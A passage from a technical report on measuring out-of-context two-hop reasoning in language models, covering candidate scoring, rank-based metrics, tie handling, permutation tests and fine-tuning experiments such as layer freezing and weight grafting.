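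*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured this effect on 15 models that answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. On MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, every model was more accurate when the space and the letter were treated as one token than when they were split. Most of the differences were under three percentage points, but they were enough to move Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, the same change raised Qwen's accuracy by more than 11 points. A tester can catch such errors by tokenizing the prompt alone, then tokenizing it with the candidate attached, and checking that the second list of tokens begins with the entire first list.

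If two candidates must share a first token, the tester should score the whole strings. Where that is impossible, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) offers the cautious convention of giving tied candidates the worst rank in the tie. With ranks starting at 0, two candidates tied for first place both get rank 1, so the order in which the software lists them doesn't affect either rank.

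Whole-string scoring also favors a candidate whose tokens begin another candidate. If the tokens of "Guinea" begin "Guinea-Bissau", for example, "Guinea" always scores at least as high, because its probability includes the cases where the model continues with "-Bissau". Adding the same closing punctuation to every candidate solves this.

Alternative names are relatively easy to handle when the candidates are languages, because most languages have only one or two common names. The tester can add the probability of "Farsi" to that of "Persian" before ranking, as long as they do the same for every other candidate. Adding "Persian language" as well would count it twice, because the probability of "Persian" already includes it.

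Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when synonyms cannot change which candidate wins. If the probability left over after adding up all the candidates is smaller than the gap between the top two, the winner stays the same however that remainder is divided among synonyms. With two candidates at 0.55 and 0.35, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the winner cannot change. In the worked example, A and B together hold only 0.0625, which leaves 0.9375 against a gap of 0.0175, so the bound cannot rule out a different winner. Many FIRST-HOP prompts may be like this, because a sentence can continue after "speak" in many ways that do not name a language.

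### Chat formatting and the wording of the prompt

Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn, so a bare unfinished sentence is unfamiliar input. Inside the chat format, the model may give most of the probability to openings like "The people in" or "Based on", leaving little for any language name as the first word. In both cases, the tester can be comparing very small probabilities that have little to do with the fact being tested.

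A common remedy is to place the same short lead-in before every candidate. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, adds "Final answer:" and scores the candidates after it. If a passage of written reasoning is still open, the study closes it first, since otherwise the model would treat the candidate as part of its reasoning. The study also never compares an option letter with a long answer string.

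For out-of-context reasoning, the passage before the lead-in must be empty. This rules out the scoring method in *LUMOS* (2026), which uses the average per token to measure how strongly a model favors an answer. On reasoning questions, the scored text includes the reasoning that the model has written, so a high score may depend on steps written in the context.

Faulty formatting can look like a failure to reason. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, found that one family of models, gemma-4, at first gave almost equal probabilities to every option. The cause was a fault in the chat template or token matching, and the results changed once they fixed it. In a ranking test, such a fault would produce a mean rank near chance. The check on the trained facts gives some protection, because a model that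 cannot rank "Tokyo" first after "Grace Miller lives in" may have a formatting problem.

The wording of a prompt affects accuracy even when the format is right. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts for judging whether a film review is positive. Scored by plain probability, the largest GPT-3 had a mean accuracy of 72.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across prompts. Scoring by the gain raised the mean to 74.8 percent but reduced the standard deviation only to 14.0 points, so it is still necessary to try several prompts. Qian and colleagues also recommend multiple prompts, after tests in four languages. For FIRST-HOP, this means writing a handful of paraphrases of "The people in the city Grace Miller is from speak", ranking the candidates under each, and reporting the average and the spread, because the best paraphrase alone would overstate the model's accuracy.

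### Probabilities compared with direct questions

For base models, the evidence favors comparing the probabilities of candidate answers over asking the model which answer is right. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral, Falcon and MPT models on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They checked whether the plausible sentence had the higher summed log-probability, and separately asked the models about plausibility in several ways.

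The probabilities gave fairly consistent results across all the models, while Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every question they were asked. On the hardest pairs, the base version of Mistral gave the plausible sentence the higher probability 82 percent of the time, and it scored 63 percent when asked the most successful question. In the instruction-tuned version, the probability score fell to 73 percent and the score on the same question rose to 84 percent. Another wording left that version at 50 percent, which is chance. Asking an instruction-tuned model can therefore reveal more than its probabilities do, but only with a question that suits the model.

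Later work also suggests, though not conclusively, that a model's written answers can differ from its probabilities. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), training small models to give the label of the right answer in a chat format did not reliably improve how they ranked the answers themselves, so a model can evidently get better at replying while its ranking stays much the same. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites earlier research in which the most probable first token and the written answer disagreed more than 60 percent of the time on a dataset of subjective questions, and the written answer was more robust to changes in the prompt. Ozelim and Zenil had models predict the output of tiny programs from examples. Across models, the accuracy of the answers did not clearly correlate with how closely the probabilities matched an ideal predictor's.

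The disagreement on subjective questions may not carry over to a question about Tokyo, and matching an ideal distribution is a stricter test than ranking one candidate first. Still, if an instruction-tuned model ranks the correct answer low, that is weak evidence that it cannot draw the conclusion. Such a model also needs a test with written answers, which a later section covers.

Showing the candidates in the prompt is a compromise between the two methods. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it greatly increased the probability of the listed answers. It was crucial to accuracy for two strong instruction-tuned models, but it lowered the accuracy of some base models. When the strong models saw the options, correcting with a neutral prompt generally lowered their accuracy. A tester who lists the twenty languages in the prompt should therefore use the uncorrected probabilities. The tester should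 also report the result separately, because choosing from a visible list is a different task from completing a sentence.

### When the provider does not expose probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every possible next token. A commercial provider may return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, or none at all. In Ozelim and Zenil's panel of August 2026, next-token probabilities were available for 81 of the 105 model runs. These included all 56 runs on local machines but only 25 of the 49 that went through a provider.

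If a provider returns only the 20 most probable tokens, several candidate languages may be missing, and filling the gaps with a small constant creates false ties. Ozelim and Zenil noticed this when two different base models got identical scores. The scores came from local runs with the token limit set too low. Raising the limit fixed those runs, but Ozelim and Zenil could not raise the providers' caps. When a cap hides the right candidate, the tester can still report a range for its first-token rank. If seven of the twenty candidates are visible and the right one is not among them, its rank lies between 7 and 19, counting from 0.

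If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the tester can estimate them by requesting the same completion many times and counting the answers. For the frequencies to match the model's probabilities, written reasoning must be off and the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the program prefers probable tokens, must be 1. Improbable candidates require many samples. Candidate B from the worked example has a probability of 0.0225, so it has about a 10 percent chance of never appearing in 100 samples. In 1,000 samples, A should appear about 40 times and B 22 or 23 times, a gap of little more than two standard errors. Sampling can show whether the right answer usually comes first, but it cannot reliably rank twenty unlikely candidates.

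A multiple-choice question uses fewer resources but gives the tester less information. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, uses probability ranking for open-weight models and written answers for closed ones, so a difference in scores between an open and a closed model may come from the method. For a fair comparison, the tester should also collect written answers from the open models, using the same prompts and options.

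Access to a model can also end without warning. One provider retired a model halfway through Ozelim and Zenil's evaluation, so they could not complete the model's second set of tasks. Saving the raw token probabilities along with the ranks at least lets later readers apply a different scoring rule to a model they can no longer query.

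## Averaging ranks over a dataset

Each candidate gets a score for each prompt. To get one result for the whole dataset, the tester turns each prompt's scores into a rank and averages the ranks.

### Rank, mean rank and chance

Take a dataset of n test items and a list of N candidates. Write sᵢ(a) for the score of candidate a after the prompt of item i, and aᵢ for that item's right candidate. The rank of the item is the number of candidates that score higher than the right one:

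rᵢ = number of candidates a with sᵢ(a) > sᵢ(aᵢ)

If nothing scores higher than "Japanese", the rank is 0. If all nineteen other languages do, it is 19. The mean rank is

MR = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

This report counts ranks from 0, as Feng and colleagues do, but much of the literature counts from 1. Most of the debate about rank measures comes from *knowledge-graph completion*, in which a model fills gaps in a database of facts, such as (Belgium, located in, ?), by ranking the entities in the database. *Understanding the Evaluation*, a tutorial for the PyKEEN software library in that field, counts from 1 to match related work. A perfect mean rank is then 1 instead of 0, so a published value of 1.00 can mean either a perfect result or an average error of one place. Subtracting 1 converts a mean rank counted from 1 to one counted from 0.

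Suppose the model orders the candidates at random. The right one is equally likely to land in each position from 0 to N − 1, so its expected rank is

(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) / N = (N − 1)/2

If 20 candidates are scored at random, the expected rank of the right one is 9.5, counting from 0, because each of the 19 wrong candidates has an even chance of scoring above it. Averaging over items does not change the expected value.

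A mean rank therefore means little without N. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, point out that a mean rank of 10 may be excellent among a million candidates but is what random scores produce among 20. (They count from 1, so the exact figure is 10.5.)

### Balanced and unbalanced answers

In a balanced dataset, where each candidate is the right answer to exactly one item, a model that ranks the candidates in the same order after every prompt scores exactly at chance. The right answers take each rank from 0 to N − 1 once, so their mean rank is (N − 1)/2.

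This argument involves no probabilities, so the result is exact for every fixed order. It also holds if every candidate is the right answer equally often, and it applies to other statistics computed from the ranks. For example, with 20 candidates, a fixed order puts the right answer first for exactly 5 percent of the items.

If the correct answers are not balanced, a model can score better or worse than chance without using any information about the people. Suppose there are 20 items and five possible answers, one of which is correct 12 times and the others twice each. A model that ranks the answers in the same order every time, with the common answer first, gets rank 0 on 12 items and ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 on two items each. The sum is 2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 20, so the mean rank is 1.0, halfway between chance (2.0) and a perfect score (0). If the model put the common answer last, its mean rank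 would be 3.0.

One remedy is to average the ranks within each answer first, and then average those five means. The fixed order now gets (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2.0, which is chance level. Mehri and Schütze compute accuracy in this class-balanced way. PyKEEN has a similar option that gives each distinct question the same total weight, however often it is repeated. In one of its datasets, the combination of "instance of" and "human" occurs in 699 test facts. PyKEEN's developers mention that frequent entities may matter more, which is an argument for leaving the weights alone. This argument is weak for an invented dataset, because the experimenter chooses the frequencies.

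Unequal frequencies can also reverse a comparison between models. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) groups test facts by how popular their entities and relations are. RotatE beat RNNLogic in most groups, but RNNLogic had the better overall score.

A different problem arises when the list contains candidates that are never right. Huang and colleagues rank ten candidates, five possible facts (such as cities) and five possible implications (such as languages), so the formula puts chance at 4.5. But a model that has learned only that a language belongs after "speaks" can rank all five languages ahead of all five cities. If it then orders the languages without regard to the person, its mean rank is 2.0, because Huang and colleagues use each answer equally often.

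This changes how some of their results look. In a test that pairs professions with arbitrary colors, OLMo-7B has a mean rank of 1.84, with a standard error of 0.23. That seems a clear success compared with 4.5 but is indistinguishable from 2.0. Most of their other results are safely below 2.0, including the city and language results, which lie between 0.00 and 0.13. Anyone building a new list should leave out candidates that the wording of the prompt already excludes.

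### Different results with the same mean

Very different sets of ranks can produce a mean rank of 1.80 over 20 items, the value that Feng and colleagues report for the SECOND-HOP implications. Model A, below, ranks the right answer first on 18 items and almost last on two. Model B always ranks it second or third. Counting first place as rank 0, both sets of ranks add up to 36.

| | Model A | Model B | Chance, 20 candidates |
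|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 18 items at 0, two at 18 | four items at 1, 16 at 2 | |
| Mean rank | 1.80 | 1.80 | 9.5 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 90% | 0% | 5% |
| Right answer in the first three | 90% | 100% | 15% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.905 | 0.367 | 0.180 |
| Median rank | 0 | 2 | 9.5 |

For model A, the tester should look at the two failures, which may come from a faulty item or a city that the model has little information about. For model B, the same one or two candidates may rank highest after every prompt. Scoring each candidate by its gain over a neutral prompt might move many of the right answers into first place.

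*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of items with rank 0. It is the easiest measure to explain and the closest to what a user would notice, since it measures whether the model's top-ranked candidate is right. But it doesn't capture improvements at lower positions. If fine-tuning moves every right answer from rank 15 to rank 1, the model has learned a great deal, but its top-1 accuracy is still zero. *Hits@k*, the share of items with the right answer among the first k candidates, similarly misses any change in rank that happens outside the first k. Berrendorf and colleagues consider it less suitable than the mean rank for comparing models for this reason.

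The mean rank responds to every change of position, so it is useful for following a model through training. It is also sensitive to a few bad items. In a dataset of 20, one item that falls from first place to last adds 0.95 to the mean.

*Mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR, is the average of 1/(r + 1) when ranks start at 0. The 1 avoids division by zero. MRR is (18 × 1 + 2 × 1/19)/20 = 0.905 for model A and (4 × 1/2 + 16 × 1/3)/20 = 0.367 for model B. A drop from first to second place lowers an item's score by 0.5, while a drop from tenth to eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01. MRR therefore suits a test in which the top few places matter most. In language-model research, *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (2023) ranks candidates by log-probability and reports MRR.

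Berrendorf and colleagues wrote, citing earlier work, that MRR has serious flaws and that nobody should rely on it. Two years later, Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, noted that others dispute those arguments. One oddity is that falling from first place to second lowers the score as much as falling from second place to the bottom of an infinitely long list. The chance level of MRR also needs care when the list is short. Its exact value is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N, or 0.180 for 20 candidates, but Hoyt and colleagues use an approximation, ln N/(N − 1), that gives only 0.158.

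The *median rank* describes a typical item and is barely affected by outliers, but it can hide a large minority of failures. If 11 of 20 items have rank 0, the median is 0 even if the other nine are in last place.

Which model scores best can depend on the measure. Moon and colleagues give an example with three models and three test items. Counting from 1, the first model's ranks are 1, 2 and 300, the second's are 2, 3 and 10, and the third's are 4, 4 and 5. The first model has the best MRR, while the third has the best mean rank, at 4.3 compared with 101 for the first and 5 for the second. The second model scores best if 1/rank is replaced with 1/rank^0.25, a milder version of the reciprocal that Moon and colleagues propose for cases where a near miss is still useful. Real models show the same kind of trade-off. RNNLogic produces more first places than RotatE, but RotatE does better over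 positions 2 to 100.

For an out-of-context reasoning test, the mean rank and top-1 accuracy together are usually enough. With only 20 items, you can also print all the ranks in order, and then the choice of summary doesn't matter much.

### Ties

The definition of rank above counts only candidates that score strictly higher than the right one, so it places the right one first among any candidates tied with it. This is too generous, since a broken model that gives all 20 candidates the same score would get a perfect rank of 0 on every item.

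Let g be the number of candidates that score higher than the right one and t the number of others that tie with it. Berrendorf and colleagues distinguish four ways of assigning the rank, shown here with ranks counted from 0:

| Rule | Rank | Rank if all 20 scores are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | g | 0 |
| Pessimistic | g + t | 19 |
| Realistic | g + t/2 | 9.5 |
| Non-deterministic | whatever position the sorting program produces | anything from 0 to 19 |

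Optimistic tie-breaking has inflated real results. The appendix of *A Comparative Study of Distributional and Symbolic Paradigms for Relational Learning* (2018) describes how TILDE, a rule-learning program, at first got over-optimistic scores, partly because the usual formula put the right answer first in every tie. Berrendorf and colleagues reviewed published code and found the optimistic rule in eight works and the realistic rule in only three. The largest group left ties to the sorting routine. This can have the same effect as the optimistic rule, because many sorting routines keep tied entries in their original order, so the right answer wins every tie if the program happens to list it first before sorting.

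*A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) recommends placing the right answer at random among its ties. This is fair on average, but the result changes from run to run. The realistic rule is better because it averages over all possible placements and so gives the same result every time. It also keeps the chance level at (N − 1)/2. Giving tied candidates the worst rank, the cautious convention from the previous section, makes a good result more convincing but raises the chance level.

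Exact ties are more common with language models than one might expect, because many models run in 16-bit arithmetic. In the widely used bfloat16 format, neighboring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart, so two candidates whose raw scores differ by less than that may come out equal. PyKEEN's tutorial suggests checking for ties by computing the mean rank under both the optimistic and the pessimistic rule. If the two agree, ties aren't affecting the mean rank. If they differ by more than a few hundredths, the tester should recompute the scores at higher precision or look for missing probabilities that the software replaced with a constant.

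### Lists of different length

A mean rank of 1.80 is good for 20 candidates and close to chance for five. To put both on one scale, divide the mean rank by its chance level and subtract the result from 1:

S = 1 − MR / ((N − 1)/2)

S is 1 when every right answer comes first, 0 at chance and −1 when every right answer comes last. A mean rank of 1.80 gives an S of 0.10 with five candidates, 0.81 with 20 and 0.96 with 100. Since rᵢ/(N − 1) is the share of wrong candidates ranked above the right one, S is 1 minus twice the average of that share. An S of 0.81 means that, on average, about 9.5 percent of the wrong candidates rank above the right one.

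Berrendorf and colleagues introduced this score as the *adjusted mean rank index*, in a form for ranks counted from 1. (The last version of the formula in their paper contains a misprint that gives 0 for perfect ranks.) They tested it on matching entities between two databases, where the candidates are the right answers to the test items, as in FIRST-HOP. When they evaluated the same model on larger and larger test sets, its mean rank grew almost in proportion to the size of the set, while the adjusted index hardly changed. Earlier researchers had trained on a growing share of the data, tested on the remainder, and credited the improvement to the extra training, but part of it would have appeared without that training because the test set was shrinking.

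The same problem arises when a tester removes FIRST-HOP items because the model does not know the language of the city. If the tester removes five items and their languages from the list, N falls from 20 to 15 and the mean rank expected by chance falls from 9.5 to 7.0. The model's mean rank may then drop even though the model has not changed.

Lists can also differ within a dataset. When a question has more than one right answer, researchers in knowledge-graph completion usually *filter* its list, removing the other right answers for that question only. Moon and colleagues describe a query for places in Quebec on which a model ranked the expected answer, the town of Rosemère, 146th. It rose to 9th after they removed 137 other places that the database located in Quebec, and to 2nd after they also removed true answers missing from the database. Filtering would let a tester keep the Nairobi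 item from FIRST-HOP by dropping English from that one list. *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* also uses another method, which averages the ranks of all the right answers to a question. With this method, even a perfect model cannot reach 0 on a question with two right answers, since one of them has to come second.

When item i has Nᵢ candidates, the mean rank expected by chance is the average of (Nᵢ − 1)/2 over the dataset. For 19 lists of 20 candidates and one list of 19, it is 9.475. The rescaled score is 1 minus the ratio of the observed mean rank to the mean rank expected by chance.

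Rescaling needs only the lengths of the lists, so anyone can apply it to published results without having the model, according to the documentation in PyKEEN's source code. It can change conclusions, and similar corrections exist for other measures. Hoyt and colleagues found that the model TuckER had a higher MRR on a dataset with 14 entities than on one with about 40,000, but a lower one after they adjusted for chance.

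S corrects for the length of the candidate list but not for how hard the wrong candidates are to rule out. Telling Spanish from Portuguese is harder than telling Spanish from Thai, and S doesn't account for this. Adding obviously wrong candidates to a list also raises the score. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, a model that ranks all the languages above the cities but ignores the person has a mean rank of 2.0. This gives an S of 0 if the list contains only the five languages, and 0.56 if it also contains the cities. Comparisons between datasets are therefore safest when the wrong candidates are of the same kind.

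### How far from chance could luck take the result?

For a single rank that is uniform on 0, 1, …, N − 1, the average of r² is (N − 1)(2N − 1)/6. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

Var(r) = (N − 1)(2N − 1)/6 − ((N − 1)/2)² = (N² − 1)/12

With N = 20 this is 399/12 = 33.25, so the standard deviation of one rank is 5.77. For the mean of n independent ranks, the variance is n times smaller, and the standard error for 20 items is

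√(33.25/20) ≈ 1.29

Under these assumptions, a model at chance would get a mean rank below about 7.4 only one time in twenty. A mean rank of 1.80 is six standard errors below 9.5. (The appendix of Hoyt and colleagues omits the division by n in this formula, which would make the standard error 5.77.)

Hoyt and colleagues propose reporting a *z-score*, the number of standard errors between a result and chance. It measures the strength of the evidence rather than the quality of the model, since it grows with the number of items even when the ranks get no better.

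The independence assumption is weak because all the items share one model, one list of candidates and one fine-tuning run. If the model is biased towards English, English ranks higher and other languages rank lower on every prompt. In a balanced dataset, this makes 1.29 too large. A model that ranks the candidates in the same order on every prompt always has a mean rank of exactly 9.5, with no variation due to chance. In an unbalanced dataset, the estimate is too small instead. For the example with five answers, the formula for independent ranks gives a standard error of 0.32. But if the model uses one randomly chosen order for every prompt, the mean rank is 1.0 plus half the position of the common answer, and its standard deviation is 0.71, more than twice as large. PyKEEN can simulate random ranks to estimate how much a measure varies by chance, but the simulation has the same flaw because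 it draws every rank independently.

### A permutation test

A better test uses the existing scores to calculate what the mean rank would have been under a different assignment of people to cities.

Here is a small case with three people. Each row gives the ranks of all three languages after one person's prompt.

| | Japanese | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace Miller (Tokyo) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
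| Ethan Parker (Paris) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Olivia Hughes (Rome) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The true assignment picks out the diagonal, which gives a mean rank of 0. The three languages can be assigned to the three people in five other ways. Swapping Tokyo and Paris picks out ranks 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67, and the other four assignments give means of 1.00, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.67. Only the true assignment, one of six, has a mean as low as 0, so the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this good if the scores had nothing to do with where people live, is 1/6. This is too high to rule out chance, because the test includes only three people.

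Twenty people have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments, so the tester takes a random sample of them:

1. Compute the rank of every candidate after every prompt, which gives a table of 20 by 20.
2. Look up the rank of the right answer in each row and average these to get the observed mean rank.
3. Shuffle the right answers among the people, look up the ranks of the shuffled answers and average those.
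4. Repeat the shuffle 9,999 times and count how often the mean rank is as low as the observed one or lower.
5. Add 1 to the count and divide by 10,000 to get the p-value. The added 1 stands for the true assignment.

The test does not require running the model again. It is valid because the experimenter originally paired people and cities at random. If the scores do not depend on the pairing, every other pairing was just as likely to produce the observed result.

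The shuffles also control for the model's general preferences. If a model ranks the answers in the same order for every item, every shuffle gives the same mean rank as the true assignment, so the p-value is 1. This holds even in the unbalanced example, as long as the shuffles still assign the common answer to 12 items. The mean rank there is 1.0, which looks like a success against a chance level of 2.0, but every shuffle also gives 1.0.

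A low p-value doesn't require strong performance, since a model with a mean rank of 6 may well achieve one. The test also treats the fine-tuned model as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between fine-tuning runs. Huang and colleagues report standard errors that do measure this variation, using three runs with different random seeds, and some are large. Qwen-2-7B had a mean rank of 4.55 with a standard error of 2.33 when the training data paired cities with the wrong languages.

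Comparing two models on the same items requires a different shuffle. The tester subtracts one model's rank from the other's on each item, flips the signs of the differences at random many times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. If the models differ on only two items, there are four ways to set the signs, so the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.25, however large the differences are. It can fall below 0.05 only if the models differ on at least five items.

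## Training the model and reading the rank curves

Every rank depends on how the model was fine-tuned. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, changing a single numerical training setting tripled the mean rank. A tester therefore has to choose these settings carefully and track the ranks during training as well as at the end.

### The training run

Feng and colleagues start from OLMo-7b, whose developers released saved copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, from many points in its pretraining. They use the checkpoint from step 477,000. It is the last one before *annealing*, a final phase in which the changes to the weights shrink to nothing, and which might interfere with later fine-tuning. The run then goes like this:

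1. Compute the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, on the continuation alone. For "Grace Miller lives in" / "Tokyo", the loss is −log P("Tokyo" | "Grace Miller lives in"), so the model gets no training in producing the name.
2. Keep the embedding and unembedding layers fixed. They convert tokens into lists of numbers at the input, and the final internal state into token probabilities at the output.
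3. Train on *batches* of eight facts, changing the weights once per batch with Adam, a standard optimization algorithm. The *learning rate*, which controls the size of each change, is 3 × 10⁻⁶, usually written 3e-6.
4. Go through all the facts eight times. Each pass is an *epoch*.
5. Compute the mean rank of the facts and of the implications as training goes on, and plot both.

Twenty facts make two batches of eight and one of four, so the whole run updates the weights only about 24 times. This is enough for the model to learn the facts, which started near chance and reached a mean rank of 0.00 in both datasets. The implications ended at 0.00 in FIRST-HOP and 1.80 in SECOND-HOP.

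### Four patterns in the two curves

| Facts | Implications | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fall to 0 | Fall far below chance | The model learned the facts and can use them |
| Fall to 0 | Stay near chance | The model can repeat the facts but does not use them at this setting |
| Stay high | Stay high | The training failed, and the run is no evidence about reasoning |
| Stay high | Fall | The answers leaked into training, or the fact ranks are wrong |

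When both curves stay high, the learning rate may be too low, which is the obvious explanation, or too high. In a related experiment with 80 facts and a learning rate of 3e-5, OLMo-7b still had a mean fact rank of 2.2 after four epochs.

If ranks improve for the implications but not for the facts, the training text usually contained the test sentences or something close to them. Feng and colleagues produced this pattern on purpose by training a control model on some implications but not the matching facts. Its mean rank was 0.22 on those implications and 8.9 on the matching facts.

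Facts at rank 0 with implications near chance need the most careful reading, because this pattern looks like a failure to reason but has several other possible causes. The model may not have learned the second hop, or may have learned it in a form it cannot use to infer the implication. It may also have learned the training sentence only as a string of words. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) check for this last cause in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by testing the trained facts in new wording that keeps the same direction. For FIRST-HOP, a third curve could show the correct city's rank after "Grace Miller's home is in".

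Training may also have stopped too soon. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on biomedical facts new to the models, then tested them on questions that required combining two of those facts. When all the weights were trained, Qwen-2.5-1.5B recalled the facts after an average of 2.1 epochs and answered the combined questions reliably after 4.4. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed, the averages were 10.9 and 16.9 epochs.

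These averages cover only the runs that succeeded, and most LoRA runs never did. They also leave out the slowest successes, because a run counted only if the model answered correctly for ten consecutive epochs out of 30. Some of the successes may not be reasoning. Each of these runs trained the model on the facts behind a single question, so the right answer was one of the few it had just learned, and it could sometimes answer correctly by repeating one of those. Still, the delay is a good reason to train for several epochs after the fact curve reaches 0.

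### Freezing layers

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, 32 of them in OLMo-7b. Feng and colleagues tested where in the stack a new fact has to be stored for the model to use it. They froze some layers at their pretrained weights during fine-tuning. In a second version of the test, they trained every layer and then reset some to their pretrained weights.

| Layers held at or returned to their old weights | FIRST-HOP facts | FIRST-HOP implications | SECOND-HOP facts | SECOND-HOP implications |
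|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24, after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

With the first 24 layers frozen, the model learns where Grace Miller lives in its last eight layers. It can still output "Tokyo", but Tokyo appears too late in the forward pass for the model to look up the language. In SECOND-HOP, the new fact is needed in the second step, which happens in the last layers, so freezing those layers hurts performance instead. Freezing the first 24 layers improved SECOND-HOP from 1.80 to 0.50, perhaps because it forced the model to store the fact in the layers that use it.

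The fact ranks are 0.00 in every run with layers frozen during training, so the model knew the facts and the implication ranks show whether it could use them. The implication ranks don't show this for the run in which Feng and colleagues reset the first 24 layers after training. In that run, the FIRST-HOP implications have a mean rank of 8.40, but the facts have a mean rank of 5.10, so the model had lost much of the information it needed for the inference.

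The values 6.50 and 6.60 are poor but probably not pure chance. The standard error for 20 independent ranks is about 1.29, so both are a little over two standard errors below 9.5. Small differences in this table are weak evidence, however, because the figures are probably not averaged over repeated runs. Every figure is a multiple of 0.05, as a single run over 20 items would give.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, a later paper, uses a different technique and also finds two places where a model can retrieve a new fact. The technique copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one. The model retrieves some facts while processing the entity's name and others at the last token before the answer, and in some cases it needs both.

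### Data order and weight grafting

Feng and colleagues also studied how a model learns to use new facts in this way. They suggest that this happens in pretraining, when the model is trained on an implication of a fact it has already learned. To test this, they invented a new kind of implication using two made-up verbs. They paired each city with a random animal, such as Tokyo with a tiger, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger".

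They trained the model on sentences about 80 people in three orders: all the facts first, all the implications first, or both mixed together. Each order included every sentence eight times. If the model has already learned that John Doe is linked to Tokyo when it trains on the sentence about the tiger, it can learn the step from Tokyo to tiger. Otherwise, it can only memorize that John Doe is linked to the tiger.

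All three training orders gave good ranks for both facts and implications about the 80 people. The models had trained on these implications, so the ranks did not reveal the effect of order. That effect appeared when Feng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on facts about 20 new people and ranked the animals for them. The model that had seen implications first did much worse than the other two. Its mean rank did improve slightly, which suggests an additional mechanism that Feng and colleagues do not explain.

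The weight-grafting experiment tests the same idea by adding and subtracting weights. Training on the 80 facts gives weights W_F, and further training on their implications gives W_F,Impl. The difference between them should contain the step from city to animal. Feng and colleagues train another copy of the model on counterfactual facts, in which the same people have different cities, to get W_F′. They then add the difference:

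W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

If Jane Doe is now paired with Tokyo, the grafted model should choose the tiger for her, even though she was paired with another animal in training. The control instead adds the change produced by training the original model on the implications without the facts. That change should contain memorized pairs of people and animals but no step from Tokyo to tiger.

With the counterfactual facts alone, the counterfactual implications had a mean rank of 9.13. The graft lowered it to 1.13, while the control lowered it only to 8.38. The grafted model also ranked the people's original animals at 3.30 on average, far better than chance, so it had memorized some of the old pairs too. The 1.13 is more impressive because the two sets of animals compete for the same places in each ranking. However, it slightly overstates the typical result. Over five repeated runs with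 the same settings, the mean rank averaged 1.7 for the graft and 8.9 for the control.

### The learning rate can decide the result

For the two-hop tests, Feng and colleagues tried four learning rates and four lengths of training, with five random seeds for each combination. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training sentences. OLMo-7b learned the facts as well at a learning rate of 1e-5 as at 3e-6, but its implication ranks were clearly worse at 1e-5, a difference that the fact curve alone would not show.

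Grafting is similarly sensitive. These are the grafted model's mean ranks on the counterfactual implications, averaged over five seeds:

| Learning rate | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 12 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 3e-6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1e-5 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 3e-5 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

More training doesn't make up for a learning rate that is too low. At 1e-6, the model learned the counterfactual facts perfectly within four epochs, but the grafted model was still at 5.0 after 16 epochs.

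Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 need different settings from OLMo. In the grafting experiment, all three did best at a learning rate of 1e-5, with mean ranks of 3.7, 5.2 and 4.6, against 1.5 for OLMo-7b at its best. With OLMo's recipe of 3e-6 and eight epochs, their mean ranks would have been 4.7, 6.9 and 6.8, overstating the gap with OLMo. Even at their best settings, the grafted models ranked the original animals above the counterfactual ones on average, so they had mostly memorized. On the ordinary two-hop tests, all three could solve FIRST-HOP at some learning rate. They did worse on SECOND-HOP, although the mean rank still fell substantially with every seed.

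### Why the test items should not choose the setting

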